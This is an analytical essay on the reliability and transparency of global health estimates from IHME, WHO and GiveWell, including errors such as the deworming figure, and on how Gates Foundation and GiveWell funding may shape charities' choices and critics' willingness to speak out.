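WHO set up a reference group on health statistics in 2013 and invited Murray to join. The group began work on common rules for publishing estimates, which appeared in 2016 as the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER). IHME, WHO and the Gates Foundation all took part in writing them. Researchers who follow the guidelines document and share their data inputs, methods and results.

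By then Murray was making much the same argument as his critics. In *Expanding Transparency in Health Estimation*, Murray (2017) wrote that health scientists had for decades expected decision-makers to trust them as experts, and that how most published estimates were made remained a mystery. IHME's *Data transparency* describes the institute's research as fully aligned with GATHER.

Mathers agrees that things have improved considerably. IHME now catalogues its sources, releases computer code and documents more of its methods. But he says outsiders still can't reproduce even a single result in practice. Few universities or health ministries have the computers and staff. More importantly, IHME adjusts the data in several rounds before they go into the models, correcting known biases, filling in missing values and converting different definitions to a common one. Outsiders can't repeat those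 steps from a list of the original surveys, and IHME usually doesn't publish the adjusted data. Mathers says IHME refused to give UN and WHO analysts even the datasets with the confidential parts removed.

The opioid figures show how much these steps can matter. GBD 2016, which IHME published after the new rules came out, left deaths from prescription opioids out of its US figures without documenting the change. GBD 2017 put them back, and the worldwide estimate of deaths from opioid dependence rose from 86,200 to 109,500, with almost all of the increase in the United States.

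### WHO and IHME agree to work together

WHO and IHME signed an agreement to exchange data in 2015 and a more ambitious one in May 2018. Tedros, who had served on IHME's founding board, was running WHO by then. The second agreement was meant to produce a single GBD study in place of two competing sets of figures. IHME (2018) reported that both leaders had committed to publishing all the results and analytical code. WHO (2018) said the agreement would bring better data for decisions about health.

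Tichenor and Sridhar warned that a single set of figures would hide something readers could see when IHME and WHO disagreed, which is that both were estimating. They also warned that it could give the Gates Foundation, which funds both organisations, more influence over how the world measures the success of the foundation's own programmes.

Mathers thought the agreement made some financial sense, because IHME was well funded and WHO's money was shrinking while its duties grew. But member states could demand an explanation of a WHO figure, and WHO would struggle to explain one from IHME's models. In 2018 WHO tried to replace its own index of health coverage with one from IHME. A UN expert group rejected the change because it judged the new index too far removed from countries' own data for member states to accept. Mathers expected such difficulties to push a future WHO leadership back towards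 producing its own statistics. He had managed that work for sixteen years, so he may have been inclined to think it indispensable.

The two sets of figures still differ, so anyone using them has to choose one set or, as GiveWell now does, average the two.

### Where the estimates stand now

For a while, IHME's and the UN's estimates of total child deaths nearly matched. *Estimating global, regional and national rotavirus deaths in children aged <5 years* gives figures for 2013 of 6.27 million from IHME and 6.28 million from the UN. The agreement was partly a coincidence, because regional differences partly offset each other. IHME's figure was about 107,000 lower than the UN's in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region and about 187,000 higher in its African region. The estimates of causes also differed. IHME attributed 1% of child deaths in Bangladesh to diarrhoea, while WHO's experts attributed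 6%.

The totals then moved apart again. For GBD 2016, IHME replaced the UN's birth figures with its own. It estimated 129 million births in 2016, 9 million fewer than the UN, with more than half of the difference in China. It also estimated about 5 million child deaths that year, 600,000 fewer than the UN. Mathers links the lower number of deaths to the lower number of births. Fewer births do mean fewer child deaths, but the difference in Chinese births can't explain much of the gap. If 1 in 100 Chinese children died before the age of five, 5.5 million fewer births would mean only about 55,000 fewer deaths.

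The disagreement in a given country can even change direction. In 2013, IHME's estimate of child deaths in the DRC was 6% above the UN's. In the figures GiveWell used for its 2026 grant there, IHME's estimate of the share of children who die before age five was about a quarter below the UN's.

Mathers wrote in 2020 that IHME and WHO had converged on many causes of death but still had major differences over malaria deaths in adults. IHME's latest estimate is 670,000 malaria deaths in 2023, and the range around it includes both figures that IHME and WHO argued about for 2010.

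### The early Covid-19 forecasts

Most malaria deaths go unregistered, so an estimate of them can stay wrong for years. But in the spring of 2020, American health departments reported Covid-19 deaths every day, and dozens of research groups published forecasts that anyone could compare with the count.

IHME's early forecasts predicted a far milder epidemic than other models did. The Nation reported that Deborah Birx, the White House's coronavirus coordinator, used IHME's charts at a briefing on 31 March to show the epidemic winding down, but it did not. Youyang Gu, a data scientist who reviewed IHME's forecasts, said they led millions of Americans to believe throughout April that the epidemic would be over by June. He also thought many states had reopened because of them. The second claim is much harder to establish, because governors had many other reasons to reopen.

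IHME's errors were easy to spot because Murray went on television with projections for many months ahead, while many other forecasters looked only a few weeks ahead. Ruth Etzioni, a public health researcher at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, says that IHME had been using a bad model and never clearly admitted it. When IHME switched to a new model and its forecast rose, Murray attributed the increase to people mixing again after lockdown. The new model and the mixing may both have raised the forecast, but anyone who heard only about the mixing would have assumed that the old model had been sound. In the *Los Angeles Times*, Murray responded to the wider criticism by saying that many people don't understand how modelling works.

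A poor forecast of a new epidemic doesn't show that IHME's malaria figures are wrong, since the task and the methods were different. The main lesson is how quickly the forecast could be checked. Daily death counts and rival forecasts showed within months that the model was weak. By contrast, IHME published its pneumonia estimate for 2010 at the end of 2012, and more than two years later IHME, WHO and the Gates Foundation could explain parts of the disagreement but could not say who was right.

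### A deworming figure that was wrong by a factor of 96

Cost-effectiveness figures, like figures for malaria deaths, are estimates, because nobody observes a cost per DALY. In 2006 the Disease Control Priorities Project, a joint effort of the World Bank, WHO, the US National Institutes of Health and the Population Reference Bureau, published a large report comparing health programmes. A $3.5 million Gates Foundation grant paid for most of the project. The report estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY, which made deworming look like the second-best buy in global health.

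GiveWell thought the report's published figure looked too good. It wrote to six scholars over several months, eventually obtained the spreadsheet, and found five errors. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* explained in 2011 that the report's own method, without those errors, gave $326.43.

Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from one symptom, a mental impairment that roundworm can cause in children. The spreadsheet had 45,060 cases among 208,530 Latin American children, or 22%. The 45,060 came from a table that gave the number of children *at risk* per 100,000, and only 5% of those at risk have the symptom. Whoever built the spreadsheet had also applied the figure to too small a population. The correct number of cases was about 470.

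The spreadsheet also gave the symptom a disability weight of 0.463, nearly as high as the weight for blindness. The correct weight was 0.024, the same as for anaemia. The mistake came from the GBD's published tables, which had the weights for two symptoms swapped. Mathers confirmed the swap when GiveWell asked. WHO had noticed it and corrected its own spreadsheets, but the wrong weight was still in print.

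A quick check could have caught the problem. If 22% of the 110 million children in that age group in Latin America had a condition with a weight of 0.463, the group would lose 11.2 million DALYs a year. The GBD volume that accompanied the report put the group's total loss from roundworm at 31,000 DALYs.

Nobody seems to have made that check in five years, although the chapter had 18 authors and many people cited the figure. GiveWell and Giving What We Can, another group that recommends charities, had both used it. The Gates Foundation gave a further $4.4 million to publicise the report's findings. Nothing suggests that the foundation caused the errors or knew about them, but its money helped to spread a wrong number.

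The correction did not make deworming a bad programme. When GiveWell included long-term effects, which the original method ignored, the cost fell to $138 per DALY, and a volunteer's separate calculation gave about $83. GiveWell's first attempt at the correction also contained mistakes.

GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*, also from 2011, argued that a simple estimate leaves too much out and can change greatly with one input, while a detailed one is so hard to follow that the experts who might spot an error never look. In aid, it warned, "one can use a completely wrong figure indefinitely without ever finding out". Carl Shulman, a reader, replied that $3.5 million was tiny compared with the billions that governments spend on aid, and suggested paying independent teams a similar sum to challenge the existing estimates.

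### Checking GiveWell

Eleven years later GiveWell did pay people to criticize its own estimates, after outsiders had found a weak point in its deworming model. The model assumed that children treated for worms would earn more for 40 years, with no decline in the benefit. *Deworming and decay*, a July 2022 report from the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research group, pointed out that the benefit shrank over time in the main trial GiveWell relied on. GiveWell told the institute that it knew this, but that it had strong prior beliefs about how the effects would last and had already discounted the evidence heavily for other reasons. It had never publicly explained why it assumed no decline.

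GiveWell came to agree with much of the criticism. It expected to cut its estimate for deworming by 10% to 30%, and thought an earlier correction would have influenced between $2 million and $8 million in grants. It gave the institute $20,000, and in September 2022 it opened a contest for other critics.

The contest drew 49 entries, Isabel Arjmand of GiveWell reported when announcing the winners. Two first prizes of $20,000 each, eight prizes of $5,000 and 39 of $500 came to about $100,000. One GiveWell researcher went through all the entries and found 100 separate suggestions. GiveWell expected the suggestions to shift some money between programmes but not to add or remove any recommended charity.

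Noah Haber won a first prize for an argument about uncertainty. Suppose twenty programmes are all truly worth 8x and the funding bar is 10x. GiveWell can estimate ten of them precisely, while its estimates for the other ten may be off by 4x in either direction. The only programmes that pass will be uncertain ones that GiveWell has overestimated. Haber proposed simulating the whole range of results for each programme. GiveWell agreed the problem was real but worried that simulations would make its models harder for outsiders to follow, the dilemma it had described in 2011.

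Some entrants had misread the models. They proposed changes that GiveWell had already made in another spreadsheet, or thought it had left out deaths that malaria contributes to indirectly. Arjmand accepted much of the blame and admitted that one bed net calculation was badly structured and confusing. GiveWell had already fixed it internally but hadn't published the new version. GiveWell was less receptive to Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow. He had listed possible errors in the models, and GiveWell replied that each one either wasn't an error or wouldn't change a grant.

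GiveWell set the questions and judged the answers, and the contest covered only its cost-effectiveness models. Some readers wanted GiveWell to address broader objections, for example that economic growth does more for health than charity can, or that aid helps dictators by paying for services they would otherwise have to fund.

The Happier Lives Institute followed up with a longer list of objections in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (McGuire, Plant and Dupret, 2022). The paper objected mainly to the claim that bed nets raise children's later incomes, which supplied 34% of the estimated benefit of nets and implied that nets were four times as good at raising incomes as giving people cash. Four of its proposed changes would together cut the estimate for nets by 29%. Income makes up 21% of the benefits in the Ituri model, but GiveWell has revised so much else since 2022 that the fall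 from 34% can't be credited to the institute alone.

McGuire and colleagues argued that recipients of cash transfers were 70% richer than GiveWell assumed, which would lower the estimated value of cash by 38%. GiveWell later raised its estimate substantially. McGuire and colleagues may have been right about incomes, but the effect on infant deaths, which GiveWell and its critics had both missed, mattered more.

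GiveWell also keeps a public list of its mistakes, which it updated in November 2025. Several entries come from the internal review of its top charities, including one about its use of IHME's estimates. To estimate how many diarrhoea deaths a rotavirus vaccine could prevent, GiveWell had divided IHME's figure for rotavirus deaths by its figure for all diarrhoea deaths. For India, this implied that the vaccine would prevent almost none, although a trial there had found that it reduced severe stomach illness by 54%. GiveWell had used the numbers without checking whether the result made sense.

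The table gives the size of some of the corrections. The first four rows come from outsiders and the last two from GiveWell's own review.

| Problem | Effect on estimated cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|
| 2006 report: errors in the deworming spreadsheet | 96 times lower |
| Deworming: benefits fade over time | 10% to 30% lower |
| Bed nets: income gains look too large | 29% lower, by the critics' calculation |
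| Water treatment: several inputs | Changes by 5% to 10% |
| Bed nets in the DRC: families get nets elsewhere | 15% to 30% lower |
| Vitamin A: overlap with an antibiotic programme | About 20% lower |

The corrections to GiveWell's models are small compared with the deworming error in the 2006 report. A 30% cut, like an error in a burden estimate, would mainly matter for programmes near the funding bar. This is somewhat reassuring about the models, but critics mostly check the inputs a model already includes, because it is easier to change a visible input than to notice a missing one.

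One entry on the list is a spreadsheet error that led GiveWell in 2018 to recommend $10.4 million for a deworming charity instead of $10.3 million. The charity itself reported the error, although it stood to gain from the extra money.

### Rerunning the calculation

To test its objections, the Happier Lives Institute copied GiveWell's spreadsheet, changed one number at a time and recorded what happened to the result. It needed no permission or special equipment. Nobody outside IHME can do this with a GBD estimate. Outsiders can read the code and look up the sources, but they don't have the adjusted data that the code needs. Mathers suggests that IHME start by testing whether the confidential data make any real difference to its results. If they don't, outsiders could do useful checks with the rest of the data.

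The Happier Lives Institute can run GiveWell's model but admits that it can't always explain why changing an input changes the result. For instance, GiveWell discounts the evidence for deworming by 87%, partly because it comes from a single long-term study. Reducing the discount to 80% would leave 20% of the measured benefit instead of 13%, which ought to raise the estimate by about half. In the institute's copy of the model, the estimate rose by only 21%, presumably because other parts interact with the discount.

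GiveWell has also kept private most of its reviews of possible programmes since 2016, and critics can't dispute the rejection of a programme without knowing the reasons for it. In November 2025, GiveWell had still not published its explanations for 22 grants approved more than three months earlier.

Some of GiveWell's inputs come from IHME, and outsiders can't see how IHME produced them. A critic who thinks that GiveWell has the wrong malaria death rate for Chad can enter a different one and see how the estimate changes, but would have to ask IHME for the data to find out how it arrived at the original rate.

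## Organisations that changed course, and some that refused

When a charity replaces a programme that its funder rates poorly with one that the funder rates highly, the cause could be persuasion, pressure or selection. The switch alone isn't enough to tell which, but each explanation predicts different things about what happens next.

| | Persuasion | Pressure | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money stops | The charity keeps its new priorities | The charity returns to its old ones | The charity shrinks but keeps the priorities it always had |
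| The estimate changes but the money doesn't | The charity responds | Little happens | Little happens |
| Other charities never took the money | Some make the same change | They carry on as before | They carry on as before, with a smaller share of the field |

Persuasion and pressure are hard to tell apart in real cases. A charity may have to close an expensive programme it still believes in when the grant ends, which looks like pressure. An unfunded charity that copies a funder's favourite programme may look persuaded when it is hoping for a grant. The most informative cases are those where the estimate and the funding changed at different times.

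### The numbers that moved Gates

In the earliest case, the estimates influenced the funder. Gates read the 1993 figures before his foundation had settled its health priorities. When the foundation launched in 2000, Murray was at WHO. *Why invest in health evidence?* (Cheney, 2017) reports that the founders decided early to use GBD metrics to choose what to work on.

Gates was one of the richest people in the world, so nobody could have used a grant to pressure him, and persuasion is the natural explanation. It is less clear how much the figures influenced his choice. Cheney's article is based on an interview with Murray a month after the foundation had promised IHME $279 million, and Gates might have chosen childhood infections anyway. But the estimates reached him before he had a health programme to defend, which probably made them easier to act on.

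Tichenor and Sridhar report that the foundation required IHME to redo the GBD every year, on the grounds that the foundation uses the results to inform its grants. But it doesn't publish the reasoning behind those grants, so outsiders can't tell how often the estimates now affect them. Murray told Cheney that the foundation also wanted forecasts, so that it could compare progress against a disease with the progress that rising incomes and better education would have brought anyway. This suggests that it wanted more than flattering numbers.

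### GiveDirectly keeps giving cash

GiveDirectly's history separates the influence of the estimate from the influence of the money better than any other charity's. GiveDirectly kept giving cash, although GiveWell has directed no money to GiveDirectly's standard programme since 2015 apart from incentive grants. GiveWell gave these grants to top charities partly to encourage other organisations to meet its criteria.

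GiveDirectly also openly objected when GiveWell planned to hold about $110 million over into 2022 because it expected to find better uses for the money later. GiveDirectly called this "odd timing" in the middle of a pandemic. It was still one of GiveWell's top charities and had something to lose, since by its own account thousands of its donors first gave after reading GiveWell's evaluation.

GiveDirectly lost its status as a GiveWell top charity in August 2022. GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* explained that a top charity now needed programmes at least ten times as cost-effective as cash. GiveDirectly's programme was itself the benchmark, so it could not pass. GiveWell said its view of the charity had not changed, but it stopped accepting donations on GiveDirectly's behalf. The next day, Giving What We Can's *Update to our recommended global health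 and development charities* (2022) announced a lower category for the charities GiveWell had dropped.

GiveDirectly answered within days and did not change its programme. Its *Why giving directly still means giving well* (2022) objected that GiveWell applies the values of a fairly small number of people to millions. It argued that each recipient's values should count most, and accepted that letting recipients choose might sacrifice some efficiency. It also pointed out that GiveWell was directing about $500 million a year while governments were spending $178 billion on aid. GiveWell's bar might suit its own budget but be a poor guide for everyone else's, since few programmes other than cash could absorb sums that large.

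In 2024, GiveWell tripled or quadrupled its estimate for cash transfers. *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) explained that this would not change GiveWell's grants, because the programmes it funded were still at least twice as good as cash. Almost half of the increase came from a study in Kenya, which found that each dollar given to poor families added $2.50 to the local economy. According to GiveDirectly, the study had been public as a working paper since 2019, but GiveWell did not include it until the 2024 review. In 2022, GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Changes to our top charity criteria”* had guessed that the study might make a difference of about 2x and so would probably not change its recommendations.

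If GiveDirectly had abandoned cash transfers in 2022 because of GiveWell's low estimate, it would have acted on a figure that GiveWell more than tripled two years later. GiveWell was still right, by its own values, that other programmes did more good per dollar. But a charity that changes course whenever its evaluator's estimate is low will sometimes do so because the evaluator made a mistake.

### GiveWell pays for new kinds of cash

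In March 2025, GiveWell gave GiveDirectly a small grant to look for more cost-effective versions of its programme. GiveDirectly proposed four, and in November GiveWell agreed to pay about $4.6 million to test three of them. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly* (2026) compares both organisations' estimates with a bar of 6x and gives GiveWell's forecast of whether it will fund each version further.

| | What the pilot tests | GiveWell's estimate | GiveDirectly's estimate | Chance of more GiveWell money |
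|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Grants to local businesses shortly before households get cash | 6x | 8x | 57% |
| Mozambique | Cash for young adults in very poor villages | 5x | 8x | 36% |
| Uganda | Cash for villages near a new footbridge | 4x | 6x | 20% |

GiveDirectly says it chose the pilots because they could plausibly raise its impact "by GiveWell's standards". In Mozambique, it is looking for people who live on little more than a dollar a day because, it says, GiveWell's model puts a higher value on gains for the very poorest. GiveDirectly objected to GiveWell's weights in 2022, but by 2026 it was designing programmes to score well under them.

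This looks like a response to the prospect of funding. GiveWell has said that GiveDirectly could be a good candidate for large amounts of money if one of the versions passes the bar. That prospect could lead a charity to start designing programmes around the model without anyone threatening it.

Still, GiveDirectly was considering such changes before GiveWell paid for any. In its response to the 2024 revision, GiveDirectly said it was exploring cash for families at high risk of losing a child, and expected this to do much better in GiveWell's model. It has since started a separate project in Kenya that gives cash to pregnant women and new mothers, and judges it mainly by the health of the women and their children. GiveWell also thinks GiveDirectly might have found other funding for the three pilots, so it reduces their estimated value by a third.

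The change is small so far. The pilots will hand out about $3.4 million, or 4% of the $84 million that GiveDirectly expected to deliver in Africa in 2024, and the standard programme continues. GiveDirectly has promised to expand any version that outperforms it. If a pilot goes well by GiveDirectly's standards, GiveWell declines to fund it further, and GiveDirectly expands it anyway with other donors' money, that would be good evidence that GiveDirectly was persuaded. GiveWell forecasts a 43% chance that it won't put more money into even the most promising of the three pilots soon after that pilot ends.

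### Deworming, and a programme that its own charity stopped

GiveWell removed four deworming programmes and GiveDirectly from its top charity list. The END Fund, Evidence Action, SCI Foundation and Sightsavers ran the deworming programmes (Green 2022, *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*). GiveWell had started to require a high likelihood of substantial impact, and it thought deworming had only a small chance of raising incomes by a large amount.

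In this case the four organisations' status changed, but their funding could continue. GiveWell still rated deworming as highly cost-effective and expected to keep funding it from another fund. If the organisations kept treating children for worms, that would fit persuasion, pressure and selection equally well. Evidence Action's deworming programme, at least, grew out of research by the economist Michael Kremer, not a GiveWell idea.

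Evidence Action's No Lean Season, which helped people in Bangladesh pay for travel to find seasonal work, is a better test. GiveWell made it a top charity in November 2017. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action's No Lean Season*, in mid-2018 Evidence Action brought GiveWell disappointing preliminary results from a new trial. The two organisations agreed that the programme should come off the list, and Evidence Action said it was not seeking more money for it. In an interview broadcast by WJCT (2019), Karen Levy of Evidence Action said that the organisation tests its programmes at every stage, and that if one has no impact, "then we'll shut it down".

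Here the charity itself told the funder about the bad results, and it stopped raising money before anyone had withdrawn funding. Pressure doesn't easily explain that, though Evidence Action also had a deworming programme on GiveWell's list, and hiding a failed trial could have damaged that programme. But the evidence that changed Evidence Action's mind came from a trial of its own programme. It was clearly willing to act on bad results, and may have been willing even without GiveWell.

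The trial was only one reason Evidence Action ended No Lean Season. It had planned to spend its remaining funds on running and studying the programme in 2019 and 2020. GiveWell reports that Evidence Action's leaders then received allegations of a forged government approval and a request for a bribe. Evidence Action says that the trial results and the end of its partnership with the local organisation running the programme made rebuilding too costly compared with its other work.

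### New Incentives changes its programme twice

New Incentives, the charity that pays for infant vaccinations in Nigeria, started with a different aim. In June 2014 it began paying pregnant women with HIV to get treatment that protects their babies from the virus. GiveWell had recommended a $100,000 grant that year, and GiveWell's *New Incentives* gives two main reasons: there was good evidence for paying people on condition that they do something, and the founder, Svetha Janumpalli, was willing to let GiveWell examine the work closely. GiveWell had therefore selected a charity whose attitude it already liked.

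New Incentives first changed course in 2015. Its programme was reaching too few women with HIV to justify its running costs, according to GiveWell (2016), so it began paying other women with high-risk pregnancies to give birth in clinics. The charity could see the shortfall in its own enrolment figures.

GiveWell's analysis played a larger part in the second change. GiveWell reviewed the evidence on whether giving birth in a clinic prevents infant deaths, and decided not to make paying for clinic births a priority. GiveWell's *New Incentives* (2018) says that New Incentives decided to switch to vaccination "following conversations with GiveWell", and notes that vaccination was a GiveWell priority. The charity had first looked into paying for vaccinations earlier, in the autumn of 2014.

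In November 2016, Good Ventures gave New Incentives $368,587 on GiveWell's recommendation. Of this, $205,024 was for closing the clinic-birth programme and $163,563 was for a trial run of vaccination payments (GiveWell, 2017). A year later, New Incentives received $5.9 million to run the vaccination programme during a randomised trial. The budget included $634,660 for winding the programme down if the trial clearly failed or GiveWell decided not to continue.

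New Incentives attributes its change of course partly to conviction. In the charity's post *Svetha Janumpalli at EA Global* (2023), Janumpalli recalls that the whole team was emotionally attached to the clinic-birth programme, and that GiveWell's objectivity and ability to ignore money already spent inspired her to let it go. The same post says that funding tied to cost-effectiveness shaped the charity's "values and behavior" and led it to vaccination. She called her talk "A Tale of Two Incentives", comparing the cash her charity gives parents with the grants GiveWell gives charities. In both cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of conviction. A mother who collected about $11 over five clinic visits, the amount on offer in 2017, may also have believed in vaccines, and the clinic's records could not show which brought her in.

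New Incentives also had money from the Gates Foundation, whose *New Incentives* (2014) records a $100,000 grant for the HIV work. The grant was due to run until about May 2017, so it was still in force when the charity moved to vaccination. But it was very small compared with the millions that GiveWell could offer. GiveWell thought that without its 2017 grant, New Incentives might look for funding elsewhere or switch programmes again.

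We can't tell from the record whether New Incentives was persuaded or pressured to change course, because the funding never stopped. The trial found that the payments substantially increased vaccination, and GiveWell named New Incentives a top charity in 2020. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reports that GiveWell has directed more than $120 million to the programme since then. By 2025, according to New Incentives, it was working in 7,189 clinics. If GiveWell had withdrawn its support in 2020, the charity might have kept looking for ways to pay for vaccinations, gone back to working with pregnant women, or closed.

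The switch seems to have done a great deal of good, whether or not pressure caused it. GiveWell now estimates that its original grant was 25 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, up from a predicted 11 times. If the charity did switch because of pressure, it probably ended up with a better programme.

### Choosing charities, and starting new ones

GiveWell has changed what gets funded much more often by choosing between programmes than by getting them to change. According to an older GiveWell post, it typically stops considering a charity that looks less than two or three times as cost-effective as cash transfers. In August 2022, GiveWell had a list of about 350 possible new programmes. It was investigating around 60 of them and thought that about 15 of those could lead to grants. A charity can pass this screening without changing anything it does.

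Water treatment in Malawi began before GiveWell funded it, though GiveWell's money may have expanded it. In 2022 GiveWell recommended up to $5.5 million for a programme there that adds chlorine to water inside the supply system. Evidence Action was already running chlorine dispensers in the country in 2020, as part of a network with more than 54,000 community volunteers and promoters (Evidence Action, 2020).

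Cheney (2016), in *Why GiveWell is rethinking its approach*, reported that GiveWell saw "limited promise" in further investigations of existing charities, and more in helping to create new ones. By then GiveWell had been publishing recommendations for almost a decade. If its reasoning or money had been changing the minds of many established charities, it should have found more and more of them that met its criteria. The report is therefore some evidence that neither persuasion nor the hope of a grant was leading many charities to change. Large charities may have found such changes impractical, since many of them run dozens of programmes and raise most of their money from donors who have never heard of GiveWell.

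Charity Science Health, one of the new organisations, launched in mid-2016 to send parents in India text messages reminding them to vaccinate their children. According to Joey (2016), in *Charity Science Health receives GiveWell Experimental grant and other updates*, its founders had spent six months comparing ways to help poor people, and this was the strongest they found. GiveWell then supplied $200,000 of the charity's first $250,000.

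The founders chose the programme before GiveWell paid for it, using a method much like GiveWell's. They may have learned the method from GiveWell, in which case its analysis persuaded them before they had a charity to run. They may also have known what GiveWell would pay for. A new charity has no earlier priorities to compare with its current ones, so we can't use the usual tests to tell these explanations apart. Either way, GiveWell's money let people who already thought as it did build an organisation.

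### Two refusals

IHME has no grants to withhold, so its estimates should be easier to refuse than GiveWell's. In 2018, two large institutions refused IHME's estimates after their own leaders had tried to use them.

In autumn 2017 the World Bank's president, Jim Kim, announced that the Bank and IHME would together rank countries by *human capital*, meaning the health and education of their people. Kim wanted the ranking to use GBD estimates, but the Bank and IHME each produced their own index.

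At a talk in July 2018, someone asked a member of the Bank's team why it wasn't using IHME's data. Tichenor and Sridhar, one of whom was in the audience, report that the team had gone to IHME first but found that many of the estimates rested on very little real data. The team member said that if the Bank used them, its staff could not show a finance minister which survey a figure had come from. They would also find it harder to argue for better data collection, because the gaps would seem to have been filled already. And a country's score could change from year to year because IHME had revised its methods.

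These are mostly objections to using the numbers for a particular purpose. A ranking meant to shame a government into spending more on schools and clinics won't work if the government can dismiss the figure as the output of a computer model in Seattle. The Bank could accept GBD estimates as reasonable guesses and still not want them in its index, and Tichenor and Sridhar note that it has used IHME's data at other times. But this account depends on one staff member's public remarks, and organisations often have further reasons for ending a partnership.

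The UN expert group that turned down IHME's index of health coverage had similarly objected that it was too far from countries' own data. Mathers adds that member states had pressed WHO not to use the index. In his view, many developing countries have little interest in results from a project led by American academics and much more in UN figures. WHO normally gives governments about a month to comment on their countries' estimates before publication. IHME's index would have given governments less influence over a number that others use to judge them, so their objections were not purely scientific.

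Neither body needed IHME's work, approval or money to carry on. The Bank had enough economists to build its own index, and WHO already had one. Both also answered to governments, so they had reason to care whether a minister could recognise the figures.

WHO's leadership was in a weaker position than the expert group because it depended on voluntary contributions and grants. By 2020 these made up about 80% of WHO's budget, and the Gates Foundation was WHO's second-largest contributor. The leadership wanted IHME's index, but the expert group, which answered to governments, rejected it. We would expect this if WHO was under pressure, but WHO's shortage of money for statistics and Tedros's long connection with IHME are more ordinary explanations. WHO had also refused to endorse GBD 2010, when the foundation was already a major force in global health.

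GiveDirectly could refuse for much the same reasons as the Bank. It had other donors and its own view of what aid should achieve. New Incentives was small and had few other sources of money when GiveWell turned down its clinic-birth programme. Among these few cases, the organisations that depended less on the funder disagreed more often. Financial pressure would produce this pattern, but so would expertise, because an organisation with its own economists is more likely to notice errors in someone else's estimate.

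### Health ministries

Governments using the GBD to set their own budgets would be the clearest evidence of persuasion, but IHME has had trouble finding out who acts on its work. According to Tichenor and Sridhar, IHME counts citations, tracks visits to its online charts, asks its collaborators, and looks at nominations for the Roux Prize, a $100,000 award for using health data. These sources show plenty of use by researchers and global health organisations, but less by health ministers and local politicians.

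Murray seemed to agree in 2017, when he told Cheney that decision-makers could use the estimates much more and that national discussions about priorities needed to include them. He mentioned India and Brazil as places where local researchers and officials were deeply involved in the work. A ministry could well be more willing to trust results that its own experts had helped to produce.

But involvement and citations can't show that a budget changed. A health minister who already wants to spend more on heart disease will find a GBD figure that supports doing so and will probably quote it. To tell whether the figure changed the budget or only supported a decision already made, one would need to know what the ministry planned to spend before it saw the estimate, what it spent afterwards, and whether it kept to the new plan when the next GBD round revised the number.

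## What insiders, contracts and critics say about concentrated authority

Outsiders can see when a charity closes a programme, but usually nobody else finds out when an official notices a flaw in an estimate and decides not to mention it. To learn whether a funder's money keeps people quiet, researchers and journalists have had to ask them, obtain contracts or survey grantees anonymously.

### A reason to keep quiet

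*The IHME in the Shifting Landscape of Global Health Metrics* (Mahajan, 2019) examines how IHME came to overshadow WHO. According to The Nation, a UNICEF official told Mahajan that the agency was receiving millions of dollars from the Gates Foundation for its polio campaign in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The official feared that criticising IHME in public could alienate the foundation, and said, "We cannot jeopardize that campaign."

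This fits the definition of pressure given at the start, because the official kept quiet for the sake of the money, although IHME itself gave UNICEF none. But the evidence is one anonymous person's account, which described a fear rather than a threat. The foundation might have taken the criticism well.

Some scholars call this reluctance the "Bill chill". In Undark's *The Gates Foundation's Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews* (July 2025), the political scientist Jeremy Youde suggests that it may partly explain why so many health experts praise the foundation. Every university mentioned in the article had received at least one Gates grant.

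Some people with ties to Gates money publicly question the foundation despite the chilling effect. David McCoy, a persistent critic, works at a United Nations institute that has received Gates money. Sally Stansfield, one of the foundation's first employees, was running a Gates-funded programme at WHO when she asked what controls exist if the foundation "isn't getting it right", according to Global Policy Forum. Some people keep quiet for other reasons. One academic asked The Nation for anonymity to avoid provoking Murray, who he said turns professional disagreements into personal accusations.

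When grantees are even partly reluctant to criticise an estimate, their silence is weak evidence that it is sound. Suppose five organisations independently notice a serious flaw in an estimate. If each has a 90% chance of speaking up, the chance that all five stay silent is 1 in 100,000. If each has only a 20% chance, because all five depend on the same funder, it is about 1 in 3.

### The malaria chief's memo

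In late 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria programme, wrote a memo about the Gates Foundation to his boss, Margaret Chan. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) reported it in The New York Times. The foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, while worldwide spending had been as low as $84 million a year in the late 1990s. Kochi called the money crucial but complained that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" in which each had an interest in protecting the others' work, which made independent reviewers harder to find.

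His example was a proposal to give babies an old malaria drug, Fansidar, when they came in for vaccinations at two, three and nine months. In early studies this cut malaria cases by about 25%. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could cause rare fatal reactions, and resistance to it was growing. WHO's scientists had doubts, and Kochi wrote that the foundation and the scientists it funded met WHO's objections with "intense and aggressive opposition".

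Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that the foundation encouraged outside review and did not hold scientists captive. A WHO spokeswoman said the memo expressed one department's view, and that the committees that set WHO's policies included people without Gates funding. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert, thought Kochi was "dead right", but said scientists feared the foundation's malaria chief, not the foundation. Yamada called that description of her inaccurate.

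Kochi is a better source than most because he signed his complaint and was close to the events. He had lost an earlier post at WHO partly because he offended donors such as the Rockefeller Foundation, which could mean that he said what others were afraid to say or that he quarrelled easily with donors. Researchers who believe a treatment saves babies will argue hard for it whoever pays them, so fierce opposition doesn't by itself show that money was the cause. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) repeats the story but credits The New York Times, so it isn't an independent source.

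### What the contract allowed

The Nation used a public records request to obtain a grant agreement between the Gates Foundation and IHME. The agreement gave the foundation approval over new hires to IHME's executive team and oversight of press releases about the work it funded, which is most of IHME's research.

A contract doesn't depend on memory or grudges, but it shows only what the foundation was allowed to do. Nobody has reported that the foundation blocked a hire or rewrote a press release. Funders of large research projects often want a say in who leads them, but control over press releases is harder to reconcile with IHME's principle that health evidence should be free of political and financial interference. Neither power lets the foundation change an estimate. Still, a director who needs the foundation's approval for a deputy may hesitate to choose someone who has publicly attacked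 it.

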